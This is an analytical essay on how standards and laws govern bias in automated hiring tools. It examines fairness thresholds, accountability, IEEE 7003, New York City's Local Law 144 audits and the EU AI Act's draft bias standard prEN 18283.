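A fixed number is easy to audit and lets buyers compare products. It also prevents a supplier from choosing a limit that its product already meets. But the cancer example shows that the same gap can be trivial in one use and deadly in another. A supplier that has reached 0.80 may also see no reason to improve further, even if a better method is available. These objections are weaker if missing the number only triggers an investigation, as in the 1978 Guidelines. New York City's audit law requires employers to publish selection ratios for certain hiring tools but sets no pass mark.

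Limits set separately for each sector can reflect how much harm errors do and who suffers it. Medical experts could set a strict limit for missed cancers and a looser one for unnecessary scans. The four-fifths rule is already specific to a sector, since it applies only to employment. The drawbacks are that each sector needs its own committee, that the sector's companies may dominate it, and that one language model may serve dozens of sectors. Even within hiring, a limit that suits warehouse jobs may not suit airline pilots.

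ISO/IEC TS 12791 requires organisations to choose and justify their own acceptance criteria before they evaluate a system. Developers know their product and can match the limit to its use. Setting the limit in advance matters because a supplier that has already seen a 12-point gap can find reasons for a limit of 15. But a supplier can also set a generous limit in advance, and buyers will struggle to compare products judged by different criteria.

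This approach can leave organisations a lot of freedom. In *Algorithmic bias risk management*, a methodology for Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues (2025) ask organisations to fill in a workbook with a system's purpose, the people it affects and the threats from bias. The system's owner can supply the metrics. An organisation can also judge threats without numbers, in which case Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues recommend involving more evaluators and deciding how to compare the threats' significance.

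Bogdanov and colleagues tell organisations unwilling to accept any remaining risk that a life without risk is impossible or far too expensive. That is true, but when an organisation accepts the risk of a biased hiring tool, the people who may be turned down for jobs are the applicants. A threshold that an organisation sets for itself is much easier to defend if people from the groups at risk have a say in it.

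For a general international standard, letting developers set their own thresholds is probably the best of the three options, because no committee can foresee every use, but it needs strict conditions. The developer should record the threshold before testing, explain which errors it considers worse and who will bear them, and publish the range of gaps that fit its data. Where a sector has agreed on a number, the developer should have to justify any looser threshold. Under these conditions, the supplier of the hiring tool could choose a threshold of 10 points, but it could not claim to have met it with results from only 300 applicants.

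## Accountability as a principle and as a set of procedures

Requiring developers to justify in writing the thresholds they set does little good unless someone reads the justification and can act on a bad one. The value at stake is accountability, which the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defined in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A full description of any case therefore covers who answers to whom, for what, by which criteria and with what consequences.

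Suppose a company's works council can question the head of recruitment about the hiring tool's 12-point gap in selection rates, compare the answers with the company's equality policy, and stop the company from using the tool. The head of recruitment is then accountable to the council for the gap. If the council received an annual report but could not act on it, the company would be transparent but not accountable.

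Transparency means outsiders can see what an organisation does. It helps accountability, but either can exist without the other. For example, a bank may answer to its regulator in private. Responsibility is about whose act or job something was. The engineer who chose the training data is responsible for that choice even if nobody asks about it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty, and a company can meet it without explaining anything, as when it settles a discrimination claim and admits no fault.

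The person who has to answer for what software does often lacks the information to do so. An employer, for example, may lease its hiring tool from a supplier that bought the training data from someone else. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, where everyone contributed something and each can truthfully say that someone else made the decisive mistake.

### Is accountability valuable in itself?

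Much of the case for accountability is that it leads to fairer results. People who expect to be questioned about their work tend to check it, and an outsider may notice what they missed. On this view, no one would need to answer for a tool that was known to be fair.

Two employers could use tools that make exactly the same decisions. One explains a rejection and reconsiders it if the applicant points out an error, while the other ignores all letters from applicants. The first employer seems to treat its applicants better, even in a year when nobody finds an error. Elizabeth Anderson's idea of equal standing explains why. People who must accept decisions about their working lives without being able to question them are in an inferior position.

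One objection is that a lottery gives no reasons and wrongs nobody. That is true of the draw, although participants may still demand proof that it was random. A better objection is that the second employer is unfair, because fairness includes a chance to contest decisions, as the EU's expert group on AI held. If so, accountability is part of fairness rather than a separate value. Either way, accountability is more than a means, but only when the people affected can ask the questions. A file that only an auditor sees may improve the tool, but it gives a rejected applicant no standing to question the decision.

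### IEEE 7003 in order

IEEE 7003-2024 is the standard most directly concerned with accountability for bias. IEEE (2025) published it in January 2025 and offers it free of charge. Its stated purpose is to give the creators of automated systems processes that produce "clearly articulated accountability" and clarity about how a system targets, assesses and influences people. IEEE says creators should be able to define, measure and communicate how a system uses bias, and show that they followed best practice to avoid "unwanted differential impact on stakeholders". The standard sets requirements for process and does not specify an acceptable gap in selection rates.

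The process centres on the bias profile, a concept that the working group introduced and that the draft European standard on bias also uses. According to IEEE's *The Bias Against Bias*, an article based on interviews with members of the group, the profile helps an organisation clarify what a system is for and who uses it or is affected by it. For the hiring tool, the profile might record the definition of "qualified", the decision to equalise error rates rather than selection rates, the reasons for it and the name of the manager who approved it. A successor could then see that someone had made a choice, which would not be clear from the finished software.

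Identifying stakeholders comes early because later work depends on the list. The list should include people the system affects as well as people who operate it, so a supplier would list applicants alongside recruiters. But if the supplier lists applicants as a single group, nobody has a reason to look for a problem that affects only older women. Gerlinde Weger, who chairs the working group, wants creators to consider how people's attributes combine.

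The creators then examine whether their data represent these people, and record why they included or left out particular data. IEEE gives criteria for selecting data sets. Its article mentions facial recognition software that was least accurate for Black women aged 18 to 30. Weger thinks a more diverse team would probably have found this problem before launch. Representative data can still be biased. For example, a hiring data set can contain the right proportion of people from group B and still include the low ratings that prejudiced managers gave them.

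In the risk and impact assessment, the organisation considers what harm the system could do and to whom. The working group traces bias to developers, to the system itself and to users. Its example of bias from developers is software that manages workers to maximise output and takes no account of their health. Such software could be perfectly accurate and still harm people, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem. Users create bias when, for instance, they accept an answer because it confirms what they already believe. IEEE therefore includes guidance on managing users' expectations and stating the limits within which the creators have validated a system. A supplier that had tested its tool only on warehouse jobs would have to say that the results do not cover nursing.

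After the assessment, an organisation may decide to repair the algorithm or stop using the system. The article recommends repeating the process at regular intervals, particularly once the system is in operation, because the people it affects change, as do the ways others use it. A new setting is also a reason to return to the profile. If a large factory closes, for example, the hiring tool may receive applications from hundreds of experienced people whose careers are very different from those in its training data.

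IEEE sensibly puts purpose and people before measurement, since a tester who does not know what a system is for cannot choose a fairness measure. Its choice of audience is weaker. IEEE says creators should tell users and regulatory authorities how a system uses bias. The user of a hiring tool is normally the employer, so an applicant may be listed in the bias profile as a stakeholder without being able to read it.

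### From "negative bias" to intended bias

IEEE's original aim for the project was different. The scope, which AI Standards Hub's *Algorithmic Bias Considerations* dates to February 2017, was to help people certify how they had worked to "address and eliminate issues of negative bias". In the wording that StandICT.eu reproduces, negative bias included the use of overly subjective data and of information known to be inconsistent with laws on protected characteristics. It also included bias against groups that no law protects, if the bias reduced people's well-being and there were "good reasons" to consider it inappropriate.

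The published scope contains no such definition. Members of the IEEE working group say they soon realised that their goal was to help organisations use bias intentionally, not to eliminate it. Christopher Clifton, the vice chair, gives the example of a store credit card. Everyone expects the algorithm to be biased against people who cannot pay, and removing all bias would mean deciding at random. Another member, Clare James, says that an app for women's health should be biased towards women. The group now contrasts "productive" bias with harmful bias that influences systemic inequality.

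This brings IEEE close to ISO and IEC, which distinguish desired from unwanted bias. But the old text had two tests that did not depend on the creator's wishes: the law and the well-being of the people affected. James says our intention makes bias good or bad. That works for the health app but badly for an employer that deliberately favours unbroken careers, knows this excludes many carers, and is content with the result.

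Ansgar Koene, the group's former chair, offers a less subjective test: bias is probably unwanted if differences in a system's decisions cannot be traced to differences in the input that are relevant to the task. Under this test, the employer would have to show that career breaks are relevant to the job. But it could still describe the task as finding people who will never take leave, which would make career breaks highly relevant. In Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, an announcement by a British research institute, Koene still uses the older vocabulary, saying the standard will provide "the required accountability" to show that algorithms are free of negative bias towards protected groups. A bias profile can show what the creators considered and why, but it cannot prove that the algorithm is free of such bias.

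### Tracing a value into the design

IEEE 7003 starts from bias, whereas IEEE 7000-2021, which ISO and IEC adopted in 2022, covers ethical values in general and applies from the first idea for a product to its design. A team describes how people will use the planned system and in what setting. It asks stakeholders what they value, ranks the answers and enters them in a register. It derives "ethical value requirements" from each value, then turns those into requirements that engineers can build and test. It then designs the system to reduce the risk of failing to meet them.

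Here is how one value might pass through this process for the hiring tool. The entries are invented.

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Applicants want somebody to listen if the tool gets them wrong |
| Ethical value requirement | A rejected applicant can have a person reconsider the application |
| System requirement | The system shall keep each application and score for 90 days and send every appeal to a recruiter within one working day |
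| Test | A tester submits 20 appeals and checks that all 20 arrive in time |

The links between the rows make the requirement traceable. If an engineer later wants to save storage by deleting applications after 30 days instead of 90, the register shows which value the longer period protects, and whoever approves the change has to answer for it. Without the register, the 90-day period would look arbitrary.

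The method is less helpful when stakeholders want incompatible things. Some applicants may want identical treatment, while others may want the employer to make allowance for applicants who went to bad schools. The team can record and rank both preferences, but how to rank them is a moral decision that tracing cannot settle. IEEE 7000 gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022).

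Both IEEE standards concern a particular system, while ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to the organisation that develops or uses AI. The organisation's leaders have to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of systems on people, carry out internal audits, and correct any problems the audits find. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, adds guidance on when and how to assess a system's effects on individuals and societies, including the effects of foreseeable uses, and on what to document.

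A management system specifies who at the company must read a bias profile and act on it, which the profile doesn't do. The system also stays in place when people leave. An outside body can certify how the organisation is managed, but a company could hold that certificate and still sell the hiring tool with its 12-point gap, provided it had assessed and accepted the risk through the proper channels.

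### The case for procedure

People who disagree about fairness can often still agree on how to make a decision. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed this idea in the 1990s for health insurers, who have to refuse some treatments without a shared principle for choosing which. They proposed that insurers should publish their decisions and reasons, rely only on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, allow appeals, revise decisions in light of new arguments, and submit to some form of enforcement. A patient who is refused treatment can then at least see why and try to change the rule.

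Much the same applies to bias. A supporter of equal selection rates and a supporter of equal error rates will not agree on a pass mark for the hiring tool, but both can agree that the supplier should report both results, explain which it prioritized, and reconsider if rejected applicants show that its definition of "qualified" is wrong. These duties also suit countries with different discrimination laws.

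The obvious objection is that a company can document an unfair choice. It can complete the profile by listing the groups, measuring the 12-point gap, recording that customers prefer a cheap tool, obtaining a signature and filing the result, yet leave group B no better off. The file may even protect the company. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law and found that many created policies, offices and complaint procedures that did little to change how they treated people. Courts gradually accepted these structures as evidence of compliance.

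Defenders of procedure reply that a written reason is a commitment other people can attack. Few managers would write that they prefer men, so requiring a written reason rules out at least the crudest ones. The record also gives a court or a buyer something to examine besides the software. Numerical limits don't guarantee fairness either, since a company can meet many of them by making one group worse off.

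The answer works only if somebody outside the company can see the record and has some power over the company. Daniels and Sabin included publicity and enforcement in their proposal for this reason, and a standard that keeps the documentation but drops both loses most of the argument in its favour. One city has tried to find out whether companies carry out such duties when the record is public.

### New York City's Local Law 144

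New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule. The city calls it the "impact ratio" but sets no minimum, so the hiring tool's 0.76 would be acceptable. An employer must publish its ratio to comply, whether the figure is 0.30 or 1.00, which makes the law a good test of disclosure by itself.

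New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the department's three tests: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and two other criteria 30% each therefore needs an audit, while one that gives the same tool's score 30% and an interview 40% probably does not.

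### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking through its website and its pages on job sites. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up mostly of leading internship providers and companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates.

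| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With vacancies in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without vacancies there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers posted both. Wright and colleagues warn against concluding that about 95% of employers broke the law, because outsiders can't tell why an employer has posted no audit. It may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be hiding an audit. The researchers call this "null compliance", a state in which nobody can establish either compliance or violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

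The study also undercounts notices, because employers may send them to applicants by email or post, and the students did not apply for jobs. Employers of Cornell graduates are not typical of employers in the city. These limits affect the percentages more than the main finding that, despite a law meant to inform job seekers, trained investigators could not tell which employers were using which hiring tools.

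Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80. Wright and colleagues doubt that this reflects the market, since auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Clients have a clear motive to withhold a bad ratio, because the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, whereas publishing the ratio could help rejected applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

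If a government promised not to use published audits against employers, more employers would publish them. But the promise would also remove one of the few consequences of a bad result under this law.

### What the audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

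They found that missing data on applicants' sex or ethnic origin could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. For example, a tool might select 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and reject another 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If those 40 were all women, the women's selection rate falls to 45 out of 140 and the ratio to 0.64. If they were all men, men are selected less often than women, with a ratio of 0.79. The published ratio of 0.90 would be right if the 40 were evenly divided between men and women, but the auditor doesn't know how they were divided.

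The rules let auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers in the study by Wright and colleagues omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, and most of the omissions concerned Indigenous groups. It is statistically reasonable to leave out unreliable ratios, but the published summary must still give the reason for the exclusion, the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. If the employer follows this rule, readers can calculate the missing ratio themselves.

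For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of them above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them come from the first group, members of that group are nine times as likely to get an interview.

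Other decisions remain with the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules do not settle how auditors get access to an algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. The problem of many hands makes access harder, because the law places its duties on employers but the supplier usually has the model and its training data.

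### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

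The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and public posting. These violations were not proven, but the size of the difference suggests that the department's reviews were superficial. The department had not used its own workbook for such cases or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none.

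The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. This reasoning is weak because a rejected applicant who received no notice has no way of knowing there is something to complain about. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it has this power and rarely uses it.

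This research shows where a duty to document fails. Employers decided for themselves whether the duty applied, there was no register that would reveal a missing audit, and enforcement depended on people who lacked the necessary information. The law did achieve something, because researchers could not have found the gaps in the audits if they had not been published. The research does not show whether hiring in New York became fairer or less fair, since nobody has comparable figures from before the law.

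A voluntary standard such as IEEE 7003 also lets companies decide whether to take part, but customers can make participation a condition of purchase. A hospital, for example, can refuse to buy any hiring tool that lacks a bias profile its own staff can read. This gives the hospital leverage over the supplier, but job applicants gain leverage only if the hospital shares what it learns with them.

The law could be improved in several ways. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting audits centrally, standardizing their formats and preserving old versions. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) goes beyond ratios and treats checks on a company's governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for a sufficiently rigorous audit. Adding these checks would bring the New York audit closer to the IEEE process.

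The city is also changing its approach. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale warns clients that it expects more aggressive enforcement from the department in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. More inspectors could catch employers that ignore Local Law 144, but they could do little about an employer that needs no audit because it gives the tool's score slightly less weight than the interview.

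## The draft European standard on bias

The European Union's approach is more ambitious than New York's disclosure law. The AI Act sets out general requirements for how companies must deal with bias in high-risk systems, and a European standard is supposed to turn those requirements into tests. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, so it covers the hiring tool. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. An employer that uses the tool is a deployer.

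### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the Act covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. Providers have to state their assumptions about what the data measure, which in the hiring example would mean stating that they use managers' ratings as a measure of ability. They have to examine the data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases they find. The data sets must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

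The Act emphasizes feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose the supplier trains next year's version of the hiring tool only on people this year's version selected. The six qualified members of group B whom the tool rejected never get a rating from a manager, so the new version cannot learn from those mistakes.

ISO and IEC left open what makes a bias matter. Under Article 10 of the Act, a bias matters because of its likely effects on people, whether or not the provider intended it. But the Act does not define bias or fairness, list the groups to compare, name a fairness measure or limit how much difference between groups may remain.

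EU product laws are vague in this way on purpose and leave the details to standards. This works well for lifts because everyone agrees that the cabin must not fall, and only engineers need to discuss how to prevent it. But people disagree about what result a standard on bias should achieve. The legal scholars Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer studied the AI Act and three other EU digital laws. In their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026), they describe the legal meaning of "fairness" as still unclear.

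Article 10 is also mainly about data. But a developer with excellent data can still build a tool that works worse for a small group, for example by training it to make as few mistakes as possible overall. Group A then has more influence on the training, because it has twice as many applicants.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Testing a tool for ethnic bias usually requires data on applicants' ethnic origin, but EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process such data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists it among the "special categories" of data, along with political opinions, religious beliefs, trade-union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a provider can compare women and men under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs an exception to compare people by ethnic origin or religion, and usually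 by disability.

Article 10 originally contained such an exception for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted it and put a wider one into a new Article 4a. A provider may use sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if it meets these conditions:

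- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- Nobody else receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
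- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data were not enough.

The amendment extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The legislators reasoned that deployers can cause bias too, and that bias can arise in systems that aren't high-risk. They gave the example of tools that score applications for public permits. The change makes sense for hiring, because the employer has the applications and may have set the pass mark. The employer can now use sensitive data to check whether its own settings exclude an ethnic minority.

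The ban on sharing makes it hard for a supplier to pool its customers' data to test small groups. An employer may not send the supplier a list of applicants with their ethnic origin. The employer could run the test itself and send only totals, such as 24 of 30 qualified applicants selected, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can identify an individual.

Article 4a is a compromise between privacy and equal treatment. It reflects the concern that ignoring ethnic origin can hide discrimination, but allows recording it only as an exception that must be justified. It also lets deployers use such data but expressly does not oblige them to look for bias, so an employer that does not want to know about bias can choose not to use the data. ISO/IEC TS 12791 is stricter, since it can require organisations to add such data for their checks. A European company following that specification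 would first have to meet the conditions in Article 4a.

### What the Commission asked the committees to write

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, before the Act was final. The committees missed the first deadline, which was April 2025 according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and gave them until August, which they also missed.

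The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data and quality management. On data, the Commission wanted procedures for finding and addressing bias, including discrimination by proxy. It wanted the standards to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and told the committees to gather expertise on those rights. This was unusual work for bodies more used to machines and electrical equipment, where a laboratory test can usually show whether a product is safe.

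The Commission also warned against using ISO and IEC texts uncritically. *Standardised bias?* notes that the AI Act requires the committees to consider existing international standards, but the Act limits this to standards consistent with the Union's values, fundamental rights and interests. The concept of risk shows why the warning was necessary. ISO's general vocabulary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and these objectives are normally the organisation's own. A company using this definition could treat discrimination as a risk mainly because rejected applicants might sue. The AI Act is concerned with harm to the applicants, whether or not they sue.

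### The draft step by step

The bias standard is called prEN 18283, where "pr" marks a draft. Work on it began in November 2024, according to *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN. The European committee gave the work to its group on "engineering aspects". The draft's scope includes bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from algorithm design choices. This is broader than the data sets in Article 10, and it would cover the tool that has good data but works worse for a small group.

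Napolitano describes the main requirements. Each combines a decision by the drafters with another that the provider still has to make.

| Step | Choice the draft makes | Choice left to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Groups at risk | Start from the grounds in Article 21 of the EU Charter | Which groups this system endangers, and whether to add others |
| Fairness measure | Choose and justify one for each risk | Which measure, and for what reason |
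| Error tolerance | Fix it before testing | The number |
| Tests | Test data and outputs, and show that the system is acceptable | Whether to test real-world outcomes too |
| Record | Put the decisions into a bias profile in the technical documentation | How to explain them |

The draft's most definite value choice is to start from the Charter. The Charter gives the provider a list that doesn't depend on the provider's own opinion, unlike the circular definition of an at-risk group in TS 12791. The list includes property and social origin, so the provider of a hiring tool would have to consider whether it disadvantages applicants from poor families. Many employers would never think to check this, and they seldom have the data to do it well. A postcode or school name is only a rough sign of someone's background.

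The draft acknowledges that a provider can't optimise all fairness measures at once, which follows from the mathematics in the COMPAS debate. Choosing a measure for each risk is sensible because the provider must describe the harm before picking a formula. But that description can determine the result. If the supplier of the hiring tool writes down the risk that qualified people in group B will miss an interview, it will compare true positive rates, which are 80% in both groups. If it writes down the risk that group B will remain under-represented in the occupation, it will compare selection rates and find the 12-point gap. An auditor who checks only whether the measure suits the risk could approve either version, so the auditor also needs to ask which risks the supplier left out.

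The rule on tolerances has a basis in Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, which requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. Neither the Act nor the draft specifies numerical thresholds.

According to Napolitano, the provider has to show that a system is acceptable, and this can't simply be presumed. The burden of proof is the same as in an equivalence test, and it could make the standard stricter than it looks. Suppose the provider compares true positive rates and sets a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The observed gap is zero, but with only 100 qualified applicants in group A and 30 in group B, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −16 to 16 points. The provider would need data on about 800 applicants, in the same proportions, to show that the gap is under 10 points. But if it had set a tolerance of 20 points at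 the start, the tool would pass on the existing data. The drafters chose to put the burden of proof on the provider, but how hard it is to meet depends on the tolerance the provider picks.

The draft standard requires tests of data and outputs, but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. The supplier of the hiring tool would have to examine the applications and ratings it used for training, and the tool's selections, but would not have to find out who got a job. Suppose the tool recommends the same share of each group but tends to rank group B lower, and recruiters read only the first ten names on each list. A test that only counted recommendations would find no difference between the groups, although few people in group B would be hired.

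There are good reasons to treat outcomes differently from outputs, since a provider can test outputs before selling a system, while outcomes appear later and depend partly on the employer. Still, people have a right not to be unfairly refused a job, as well as not to be unfairly ranked too low on a list. The standard could at least require providers to ask their customers for outcome figures. The 2026 amendments also require the Commission to issue guidance by 2 September 2027 on monitoring systems after they go on sale. Providers must include a monitoring plan in their technical documentation anyway, and the guidance could recommend that the plan cover outcomes by group.

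The bias profile also becomes part of that documentation. This gives it more force than it has under IEEE's voluntary standard, because the Act requires providers to keep the documentation for ten years and authorities can demand it. Equality bodies can ask for it through the authority that supervises the market, but rejected applicants have no such access. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, explains to members how to understand bias in a provider's performance measures and data.

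Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, may complete the documentation using a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. It is reasonable for the form to leave out repetition, but leaving out the reasons for a tolerance or a measure would be a mistake, because a small supplier's tool can reject as many people as a large supplier's.

### Unwanted by whom?

The published scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This phrase omits the people whom the bias harms.

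Suppose a supermarket chain specifies that its hiring tool should favour applicants who can work on Saturdays. The tool then rejects many observant Jews and Seventh-day Adventists, but neither the supplier nor the supermarket regards this effect as unwanted. Article 10 still requires the supplier to examine the problem, because the preference may lead to indirect discrimination on grounds of religion. The supermarket may have a good defence if Saturday is its busiest day and it can't otherwise fill the shifts. But a supplier that took the standard's scope literally would not examine whether the preference was discriminatory or justified.

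The word "and" makes this worse. If a supplier considered the Saturday rule unfair but the supermarket insisted on it, only the supplier would consider the resulting bias unwanted.

Supporters of the wording can point out that the scope only "includes" this kind of bias and does not exclude others. It also contains the phrase "in the context of the AI Act", which may bring in the effects on people that Article 10 covers. Under the usual drafting rules, a scope contains no requirements, so it cannot cancel the later duty to look for groups at risk among the Charter grounds. That duty applies even if a company is happy with how its tool works. The body of the draft therefore protects applicants better than the scope suggests.

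An auditor can also read the specification and see, for example, that a speech recognition system meant to understand all native speakers is faulty if it fails with one regional accent. The two companies' wishes are a useful reference point for faults of this kind, but they don't help when the companies have agreed on the preference that causes the harm.

Unclear wording could also hurt careful companies. If the supplier followed prEN 18283 and a court later decided that the standard did not cover deliberate preferences, the presumption of compliance would not apply to those preferences, and the supplier would have to prove by other means that it had met Article 10.

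The term "unwanted bias" therefore does not suit a standard meant to protect other people's rights, but it is easy to correct. The committee could define the bias that providers must address in the Act's own terms, as bias likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination. It could keep "unwanted" for other faults that the companies want to remove. National standards bodies can propose this change while the draft is open for comment. The people most likely to need the change may not know that the draft exists. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in the process.

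### The drafts on data and risk

Other standards will determine some of what goes into the bias profile. According to StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, prEN 18284 will define measures and methods for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. These terms come from Article 10, and judging whether data are "representative" requires choosing a population to compare them with. Group B makes up 33% of the applicants in the hiring example but 23% of the qualified ones, and its share of the local workforce may differ from both. The Act refers to the people on whom a provider intends a system to be used, which suggests the applicants. But if years of rejection have discouraged members of group B from applying, a data set that matches the applicants will leave those people out too.

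Authorities are already directing companies to these unfinished texts. The *Data and data governance guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, lists the drafts on bias and data sets, and an ISO/IEC series on data quality, as a future basis for governing data. A supplier preparing for the Act may therefore adopt the draft's approach before the draft is approved.

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, makes the change in the meaning of risk explicit. BSI says the draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Under this standard, a supplier therefore can't weigh the harm to applicants against its own legal costs and call that risk management.

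But the draft leaves providers to decide how much risk applicants should bear. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) explains that the draft also contains methods for checking whether a provider's measures can achieve an acceptable level of risk. The Act is no more specific, since it requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" without stating who judges it. In the hiring example, the supplier would set the tolerance for the gap under one standard and the criteria for accepting the remaining risk under another. Because the same company would set both, an auditor could find the two documents consistent with each other.

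### The first harmonised standard

EN 18286, the quality management standard, reached the Official Journal in October 2026, but ETUC reports that its draft had earlier failed to get the necessary approval in a public enquiry that closed in January. National bodies can therefore still change the bias draft considerably or reject it in its present form.

The October 2025 draft of the quality standard, CEN/CLC JTC 21's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), shows that the European committee on AI adapts ISO's language when it wants to. The committee added the word "regulatory" to ISO's definition of quality, so that quality means fulfilling regulatory requirements, including the protection of fundamental rights. It explained that quality in ISO 9001 also includes customers' expectations. If employers wanted a cheap hiring tool and did not mind who was rejected,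 satisfying them would not count as quality in the draft's sense. The committee also widened ISO's definition of an interested party to include groups and noted that interested parties include affected persons.

The provisions on consulting those people are weaker. The draft suggests that a provider checking its protection of fundamental rights can consult affected people or organisations that represent them, test the system in real conditions, and bring in independent experts or the public bodies that protect those rights. These suggestions appear in a note to a definition, and the annex on consultation is informative, so neither obliges a provider to consult anybody. The scope of prEN 18283 would benefit from the treatment the committee gave "quality", followed by a firm requirement to consult the people at risk.

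A company that follows EN 18286 is presumed to have the kind of quality management system the Act requires, but its hiring tool is not presumed to meet Article 10. For that, the company would need to follow the standards on bias and data.

### When the duties begin

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply to hiring tools on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own EU safety rules. The legislators listed the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among their reasons. The permission to use sensitive data for bias testing already applies, so that providers can prepare.

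The new timetable leaves little room for another delay. The quality management standard took about a year to get from its enquiry draft to the Official Journal. If the bias standard takes as long, it will arrive in the autumn of 2027, weeks before suppliers of hiring tools need it. They will have to comply with Article 10 even if the standard is late.

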